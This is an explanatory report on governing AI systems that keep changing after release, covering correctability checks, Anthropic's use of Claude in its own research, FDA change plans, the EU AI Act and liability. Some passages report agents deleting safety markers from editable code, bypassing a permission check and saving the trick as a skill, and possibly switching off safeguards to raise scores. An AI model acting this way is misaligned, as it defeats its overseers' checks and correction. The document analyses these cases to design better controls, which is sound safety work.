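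The experimental evidence for this is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier up to a fixed limit, then continued well past it. Its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%, but the gain on new cases from the same corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. Each gain has a reported spread of more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be chance. The classifier also never changed its own update rule. At most, the experiment shows that further training can make later corrections less effective, much as research on loss of plasticity had already shown.

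Their main proposal is to check each self-modification twice, once for performance and once for whether the agent can still be corrected. They also suggest reserving some of a model's capacity for corrections so that ordinary training can't use it up, though this may reduce performance. The agent must also be unable to edit the checks, since it could otherwise remove them.

### Which changes can people see and undo?

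How hard a change is to correct also depends on where it happens. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers:

| Layer | How visible changes are | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Only through behaviour | Test the model from outside |
| Safety and other later training | Only through behaviour | Run safety tests on the model |
| Files in which the agent describes its role and character | High | Compare versions, approve or restore them |
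| Memory | Medium, since people can read the notes but not see how much each one matters | Inspect the contents |
| Weights changed in use | Very low | Save checkpoints, test behaviour, require outside approval |

Tallam combines these considerations in a rough score for how hard a layer is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\, (1 - r)}{o + 0.05},$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects the rest of the system, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change and $o$ how easily they can observe it. With Tallam's example values, memory scores $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.65 / 0.6 \approx 0.61$. Weights changed in use score 0.90. The description files score only 0.02, even though they change most often, because people can read and restore them. The values are illustrations, not measurements, so only the general pattern is useful.

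Restoring a visible layer may leave the effects of a change in a deeper one. Tallam tested this with an agent whose description file told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. A different description told it to be decisive, which raised its decisiveness score from 2.0 to 7.0. The agent then had a series of interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it saved memories of them. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. About two-thirds of the change remained:

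$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

This was a small test, with five tasks and another language model as the judge. The agent may also simply have been following users' preferences, since its memories recorded that they liked quick, confident answers. Either way, an engineer who restored only the description file would not get the original agent back.

### Controls before a change takes effect

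Some changes are hard to undo, so it is safer to stop bad ones beforehand. Gong and colleagues recommend limiting which parts a system may change, testing each proposed change outside the live system, and having someone or something other than the proposer decide whether to approve it. They also recommend recording where each accepted change came from and what later depended on it, so that people can trace its effects if it turns out to be bad.

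The agent that deleted its markers shows why the limits need technical enforcement. The researchers protected the detector by hiding it, but they left the markers in code the agent could edit and protected them only with an instruction. If the software had inserted the markers from outside the agent's code, the agent could not have removed them by editing that code.

Changes to the approval process need the strictest control. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill, which could affect many later tasks. If the agent instead removed security checks from the procedure for accepting skills, it could let in any number of bad skills. Gong and colleagues argue that approval for such a change must come from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

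Even a fixed approval process can favour risky changes. Suppose an agent proposes two changes equally often, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and one that does so in 30%. The average rate of harmful actions across proposed changes is 20%. If the tests always select the riskier change because it completes more tasks, the average across accepted changes is 30%. To measure that 10-point increase, developers have to keep the rejected changes and test them too.

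These are recommendations from a survey, and nobody has tested them together on a system that modifies itself over a long period. A separate checker may also have the same blind spots as the system it checks, particularly if both were built using similar data.

### Is this only continual learning under another name?

Someone could object that a system which changes its own update rule is just another learning system. Wang and colleagues accept that some self-modifications fit the usual mathematical description of continual learning. The objection applies quite widely, because if we treat $w$ and $U$ together as one changing state, any system with a fixed $V$, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a learning system with $V$ as its update rule. Ordinary learning systems can also lose the ability to learn, even though they don't modify their own rules.

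A safety argument can take less for granted when a system can rewrite itself. Engineers could promise that one report would never raise a message's total by more than 1 because the filter's step size was fixed. The same issue arises with continual backpropagation, which keeps a network able to learn by resetting little-used units. Engineers can count on the resetting when they plan later corrections if they control it, but not if an agent can switch it off to raise its score.

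Self-modification is a kind of continual learning, but it deserves separate treatment when the system can alter how people would correct it. Even an agent with frozen weights can do this if it decides which corrections to write to its memory.

### When frozen models help build their successors

A model can also help build its successor without changing itself. AI companies freeze each released model but use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. At the time of publication, no system could do this.

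In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development as of August. In February the share had been zero or close to it. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

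Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, which it grouped into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore used its own model to judge that model's contribution. The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude's work speeds up the company's model development.

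METR studied the speed directly over 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

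METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to Good's argument because his conclusion requires that improvements not become too hard to find. But the finding covers only the next year, which is far short of an unlimited series of improvements.

Anthropic also has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

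Freezing each release does not limit how much the next one can differ. Between releases, the company's development process is the update rule, as with GPT-4o and Composer, and it can change the weights by any amount.

A frozen model can also pass on its faults. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which one model passed traits to another through training data it had generated, even though the data did not openly express those traits. If a model also helps write its successor's tests, those tests may miss the same faults.

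Freezing a system gives people time to examine a new version and refuse to release it. The protection this provides depends on how much they can examine. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If people had once read every line and had no more time for it now, they could read only one line in eight.

Other AI systems therefore do much of the checking. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work in August 2026. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks and sent roughly the 50 most serious to people. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Because people see so few of the records,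 that oversight already depends on how well the monitors choose which ones to send.

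## How do regulators approve products that keep changing?

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, based on evidence about that version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. A maker that later wants to make a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness generally has to apply again.

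Makers often file follow-up applications to change approved devices. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 1,678 devices of all kinds that the FDA had approved through its most demanding route by the end of 2024. Their makers had filed 53,315 follow-up applications, or about 32 per device. A company can manage that many over the life of a pacemaker, but a model that changed significantly every day would need 365 applications a year.

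The FDA and the EU now let manufacturers have some product changes assessed before they make them. Europe's aviation regulator has so far limited its guidance to models that don't learn in operation.

### How the FDA came to approve future changes

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting a maker submit a plan for later changes with its first application. The plan would describe how the algorithm might change, which the agency called a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and how the maker would control the risks of those changes. The FDA said it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full.

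In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US statute on medical devices, so a maker no longer needs a new application for a change that follows a plan the FDA has already approved. The agency published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it covers all three main routes to market.

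The final policy is narrower than the 2019 proposal. One example in the proposal was software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. The plan for this software also allowed it to start alerting nurses once it was accurate enough. In the 2024 version of the example, the plan covers only improving detection and supporting more types of X-ray machine. The statute requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it would struggle to judge in advance most changes to the approved medical uses.

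### What a plan contains

A predetermined change control plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists the maker's planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will implement each change, and whether every device will get the same change or, for example, adapt separately to each hospital.

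The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test those changes. It covers how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against stated pass marks, and release the update, including what the maker will tell users. The maker must keep test data away from the people developing the model. If an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the update.

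The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It was the combined effect of several changes that made OpenAI's GPT-4o update sycophantic.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where a plan stops:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
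| Skin lesion software for healthcare providers | Use with more smartphones that meet set camera specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same improvement, if the maker can't test it against the reference standard named in the plan |

In the first example, retraining unexpectedly gives the monitor the ability to predict. This could save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the last example, the plan includes the change, and the maker has to apply again only because it departed from the agreed test.

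If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### A lung scan classifier

Fibresolve is software that analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of these researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

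Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If any of this information is missing, the software reverts to version 1.

The update had to pass two kinds of test. Its sensitivity (the share of sick patients identified) had to be significantly above 30%, and its specificity (the share of others cleared) significantly above 80%. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, allowing for chance. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two versions' scores, the second test requires

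$$\text{lower end of the 95\% interval for } (s_2 - s_1) > -10 \text{ points}.$$

Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since −1.2 and −0.5 are both well above −10. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains were small and could be due to chance, since both intervals include zero. The plan required only good evidence that the update was not much worse.

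A margin of 10 points is quite generous. An update that really lost 5 points of sensitivity could pass if the maker tested it on enough patients to measure the loss precisely. A series of such updates could cause bio-creep, where small losses add up to a large one. The FDA's guidance addresses this by having makers compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. For Fibresolve's first update, the original device was the latest version.

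The law also limits bio-creep between products. Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA originally authorised, unless the agency has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

Another weakness of the Fibresolve test is that IMVARIA had already used the same 300 patients to test version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that this was not a new, independent validation. Reusing the patients' data once probably does little harm, and it makes the comparison between versions more precise. But the results would become less reliable if the company used the same data for versions 3, 4 and 5 too. The FDA's guidance includes a question about how makers will prevent this.

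### Are automatic updates allowed?

Under the FDA's guidance, a plan can include automatic updates, also called continuous learning, in which a device's software applies changes without human review. The agency says it will consider such plans case by case, and suggests that makers set clear limits on what an automatic update can change.

The rest of the guidance makes approval difficult for a system that learns in an open-ended way. Its maker would have to list specific changes in advance, say how it would test each one, and keep a supply of test cases that the system had never learned from. The maker would also need a way to detect a change that fails its performance criteria and then stop or reverse it, as the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA jointly recommended in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023).

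In practice, makers have released fixed versions. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices on the US market were locked, meaning they did not change with use. There is no well-documented case since then of an authorised device that learns continuously from its patients. Fibresolve has a plan, but each version is locked.

### How many devices have plans?

Few makers have used the new option of a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one.

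They also checked what the public can find out about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports the results:

| Information about the plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures describe public reporting, so a missing item may still be in the confidential plan that the FDA reviewed. But a hospital can't see that plan, and for more than a quarter of these devices, it couldn't find out from public records what the maker concluded about the risks of future changes.

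Makers that had a notification plan most often relied on changes to the label or instructions (70%). Only 33% planned a notice in the software, and 30% planned to contact users directly. A doctor who has used a device for a year may not reread its instructions and could easily miss that it now behaves differently.

A separate review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), found 37 AI devices with plans in FDA records up to April 2026, 34 of them in radiology. Dabek and colleagues counted 43. The difference may reflect poor records, since the FDA's database and its device summaries disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices. Use of the plans is growing, with 22 of the 34 cleared in 2025.

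None of the public summaries in the radiology review described continuous monitoring of performance or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Monitoring is important because a plan's tests happen before each update, and a device can become less accurate between updates without changing. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people are calling for new powers, while others consider the current ones flexible enough.

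### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers many products besides medical devices. It places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring or credit scoring as well as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body checks many medical devices, but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

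The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains this rule, describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts its weights each month using managers' ratings of recent hires. If the company described those adjustments and their effects on performance in its first assessment, it can keep making them. If the software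 starts to rank employees for dismissal, its purpose has changed and the company needs a new assessment.

This is close to the American approach, but less detailed. Carvalho complains that the Act doesn't make clear which changes are substantial, or how precisely a provider must describe future ones. The exception would cover nearly any update if a provider could simply write "the model will improve with new data", but it would be useless if the provider had to specify the exact new weights. The Act directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on the question.

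A change to a medical device that the exception frees from a new assessment under the AI Act may still need one under the EU's existing medical device rules. Khan and Saeed (2026) stress in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act supplements those rules and does not replace them. They also point out that a device built on another company's general-purpose model can change when that company retrains the model, which raises questions about who is responsible.

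For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) of the Act also requires developers to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible. Developers must take measures against any loops that remain.

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide who gets a scan, and 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. The software sends 80% of the first group for scans but only 40% of the second. If the hospital's records count everyone without a scan as healthy, they will show the disease in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second. A system that learns from those records will estimate that the second group has half the risk, and may send even fewer of its members for scans. The developer could break this feedback loop by having the hospital scan a random sample of patients, whatever the software recommends, and training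 only on that sample.

If "continue to learn" means adapting automatically, as Recital 128 suggests, the duty might not cover a model that engineers retrain by hand every three months, even though that model learns from the same distorted records.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start applying them in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Khan and Saeed explain that it also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to leave older systems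 unchanged, even when an update would make them safer.

### Why aviation guidance leaves out learning in operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, takes a stricter approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen. A company that wanted to install a model that keeps learning in operation would have no agreed way to show that it was safe.

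Under the approach of EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, a company establishes that a model is safe in several steps. It sets requirements for the model, checks that the training data represents the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, trains the model, and tests it against the requirements. It then checks that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one it tested. Each step produces evidence about one set of weights. If the weights changed in flight, the last check would no longer hold, and the company would have to show that every set of weights the model could reach was safe.

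Regulators approve a design that many aircraft share. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 500 different designs, and an accident on one would be weaker evidence about the risk on the others. Testing alone can't show that the most critical flight software is safe enough, even when every aircraft runs the same fixed version.

Manufacturers can still learn from experience by collecting data from flights, training a new version on the ground, and having it approved as a design change. The whole fleet then gets the same tested version.

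### Do these rules keep improvements from patients?

Carvalho argues that requiring devices to stay locked wastes the data they collect and lets their performance decline when conditions differ from those in their training. Approval can take more than a year. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper by surgeons, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements. Feng and colleagues' simulations showed that never updating can have substantial drawbacks.

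These are good arguments against requiring a full application for every update, but much weaker arguments for continuous learning, because planned updates can deliver most of the same benefit. Suppose Fibresolve's 3.6-point gain in sensitivity is real, and doctors use the software on 1,000 patients with the disease each year. Version 2 would then identify 36 more of them a year, so the software would miss those 36 if a full application delayed the new version by a year. If the company released tested updates every three months, an improvement would be delayed by about six weeks on average, and the software would miss four or five patients, which is the most that continuous learning could add.

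A bad update could easily do more harm than that. If an update lowered sensitivity by 10 percentage points and nobody noticed for six weeks, the software would miss 12 or 13 patients it would otherwise have identified.

Fibresolve would also have trouble learning any faster, because it can learn from a patient only once there is a final diagnosis to check its answer against. Among the patients Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues studied, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. Even a version that updated every hour would be learning from patients first seen about seven months earlier.

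The low use of change plans is harder to interpret. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. Writing a plan may cost too much, or makers may not know early enough which changes they will want. Some may see little commercial value in updating. In any of these cases, the ban on untested changes is probably not what keeps most devices from being updated, since most makers have not used the option to make tested ones.

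The rules delay improvements that nobody foresaw, such as the intensive care monitor's ability to predict instability. These may be some of the most valuable improvements, but no one has yet agreed on a test for them. A short, focused review might be better than letting the maker release them unchecked. The FDA suggested a similar review in 2019 for changes to a plan.

The case for continuous learning is stronger when a device needs to adapt to one person and its predictions can soon be checked. A device that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar half an hour ahead can check every prediction half an hour later, and a model fitted to that patient may do better than one fitted to thousands of others. Under the FDA's guidance, the maker of such a device could set limits on how far the model may differ from the tested version, and would then have to show that the device is safe anywhere within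 those limits.

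## Who answers for a model that changes in use?

Regulators can test a medical device against its stated purpose, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no such purpose. Lawmakers therefore need another way to decide which models and companies their rules cover. They mostly rely on the amount of computation used in training, the model as its maker released it, or the size of the company. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of these become less reliable guides to its risk, and it becomes harder to say who should pay when it causes harm.

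### What the rules count

Lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations, single calculations such as adding two decimal numbers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

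California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the first training run. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm, the law also defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

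| Category | Threshold | What counts as training |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Computation that directly changes the weights |
| EU: systemic risk | $10^{25}$ operations | In general, all computation that adds to the model's capabilities, including making private training data |
| California: frontier model | $10^{26}$ operations | First training run, plus later fine-tuning and material modifications |
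| California: large frontier developer | A frontier model and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |

The EU total leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model used to teach the one being assessed. A small model that learned from a much more capable one can therefore fall below the threshold.

The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final guidelines made this explicit. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not create a new model, but the provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in use. Ongoing assessment suits a learning model better than a single approval would.

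It is less clear whether learning after release counts toward the thresholds. The AI Act's explanatory text describes computation "prior to deployment", while the guidelines tell providers to track it throughout the model's life. For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens used about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. If its maker kept training it on 100 billion tokens of users' activity a day, it would pass $10^{25}$ after 88 days. The maker would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, unless it could successfully argue that learning after release doesn't count.

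### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Businesses often adapt models made by others. The Commission regards such a business as the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. If the business can't find out or estimate that figure, it instead uses a third of the compute threshold for that type of model, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a systemic-risk model and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other.

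Using a third of the 70-billion-weight model's original compute would mean training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If a company's staff gave the model 100 million tokens a day to learn from, reaching that total would take 137 years. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today and says it may change its approach.

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned but a poor one to whether it is still safe. In fine-tuning experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to make a model carry out most harmful requests. A business that did this would have used far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still decide that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. But a business that checked only its compute would conclude it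 had no new duties.

A business that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the business takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines also leave some doubt about who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the maker's computers, control of the weights is an important factor.

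### Rules for companies and bills on self-improving AI

Some rules apply to the company's conduct as a whole. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers models that the company never releases but uses to build their successors.

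Members of Congress have proposed similar rules. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, whose binding requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft would also stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. In July, two of its sponsors turned one part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

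Several other 2026 bills deal with AI that improves itself. The mildest is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August. It would have a federal testing centre track how well AI systems can do AI research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Federal evaluators could also ask companies for their own figures on how much development work proceeds without human review.

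In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced models until new safety rules exist. Their bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes another bill, planned by Representative Ro Khanna. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves.

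California lawmakers followed with AI bills on 7 December. One would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can use for recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Another would pause such work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of these requirements if Congress passed it as drafted.

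These bills mainly cover AI that builds better AI inside a few large companies. An assistant that gradually picks up bad habits from its user would mostly fall outside them. Khanna's bill comes closest to covering it, because an agent in use could also change its own objectives.

### How learning in use weakens these rules

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that learning after release would undermine most current approaches to regulating AI. Compute thresholds would become less reliable, because a model could gain abilities that one would not predict from its original training. If each user's copy developed separately, there would also be at least as many models as users.

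If a system keeps learning after release, audits done before release would go out of date, as other tests do. For example, a pharmaceutical company doing ordinary research could gradually and unintentionally teach a model enough to help someone build a biological weapon.

Rules for companies avoid some of these difficulties because they cover how a developer works, whichever model it is working on. But Wilf-Townsend argues that they too become less effective if the important changes happen after release. Today AI companies understand their models best and control what the models can do. Learning in use would pass some of that control to users, who know much less and can't run the same tests.

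The strength of this argument depends on where the learning happens. If each user's version stays on the developer's computers, the developer still chooses the learning method and can pause it or restore an earlier version. Rules for companies could then work fairly well. They would be much weaker for a model that people download and run themselves.

### Do memory and tools already cause this problem?

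Wilf-Townsend treats continual learning mostly as a future development, but a model with frozen weights can already gain abilities after release. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains". Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate models, but the paper gives concrete examples.

Some performance gains come from letting a model do more computation as it answers. With one such method, a model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Other gains come from tools and surrounding software. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Private data or equipment can also improve performance. Goemans and colleagues cite research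 in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

California's threshold is a thousand times the EU's lowest one. A thousandfold gain probably applies only to particular tasks, but on those tasks a model well below a threshold could match one above it. Adding notes or tools normally involves no training, so it wouldn't bring a business closer to the one-third limit either.

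Lawmakers have tried to cover such changes before. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data, according to a State Assembly analysis. A rule like that could easily cover too much, since nearly every business that uses a model connects it to some data.

Goemans and colleagues suggest keeping the rules for models and also regulating the companies that build especially capable systems on top of them. One objection is that the base model is still the best place to regulate because it limits what any tool can achieve. Goemans and colleagues argue that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the most advanced models still set the upper limit. In practice, it is hard to find the companies that build especially capable systems among the many that build ordinary ones.

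Memory and tools therefore already cause much of the problem that Wilf-Townsend expects from continual learning. Learning in the weights would make the problem worse, mainly because people can't directly inspect what the model has learned.

### Who should pay in the insurance case?

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the liability problem with an insurance tool. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. The tool keeps learning as an insurance agent uses it, and the agent unintentionally causes it to discriminate illegally against clients. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should be liable, and there are objections to each candidate.

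**The insurance agent** changed the tool and deals with the clients it harms, but would have trouble noticing the fault. Suppose the tool now offers its best price to 90% of white applicants and only 80% of equally suitable Black applicants. With 50 applicants from each group, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 14 points, so the agent couldn't tell whether the gap was due to chance.

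**The developer** knows the most about the model and designed how it learns. Making the developer liable would encourage it to build in limits, such as blocking updates that fail a discrimination test. But its precautions worked at release, and it may know little about insurance or never see the clients' data.

**The software company** chose to sell a learning tool for decisions where discrimination is a known danger. It can also test for the fault more easily than the agent can. It could send each agent's copy 1,000 invented applications, then resend them, changing only the details that suggest race. If 100 answers changed, the fault would be obvious. The company would have to test each copy separately, because a 10-point gap in one of 200 copies would average out to only 0.05 points across all of them.

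The software company therefore looks like the best choice to bear most of the cost in this case. The developer should share the cost if it provided no way to test, limit or reverse the learning, and so should the agent if the agent ignored a warning. An agent who deliberately taught the tool to discriminate would be the easiest to blame, although, as Wilf-Townsend notes, such users may be hard to catch or unable to pay. To avoid delaying the client's compensation, a court could let the client claim from whoever made the decision and leave the businesses to divide the cost.

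### The EU's new product liability law

Product liability lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems, and deals directly with products that learn. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by one day in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

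The insurance client could not use the new law, because it doesn't cover discrimination or financial loss on its own. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use.

Suppose a heating controller learns to save energy, lets an empty house get too cold during a frost, and a pipe bursts. Under Article 7 of the EU directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. According to the directive's introduction, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

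The maker might reply that the controller worked properly when it was sold. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if the defect comes from software still within its control. Under Article 4, a maker keeps control as long as it can send updates, even if it never sends any. Most makers of internet-connected products would therefore lose this defence. A maker who gave up the ability to send updates might regain the defence, but a court could still find that the controller was defective from the start because nothing limited what it could learn.

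A maker may still have another defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though EU countries may remove this defence for some products. If the maker still controls the product after the sale, knowledge from that later period counts too. A maker could argue that nobody could have predicted what the controller would learn, but this would be less convincing if a routine check could have found the behaviour once the controller had learned it.

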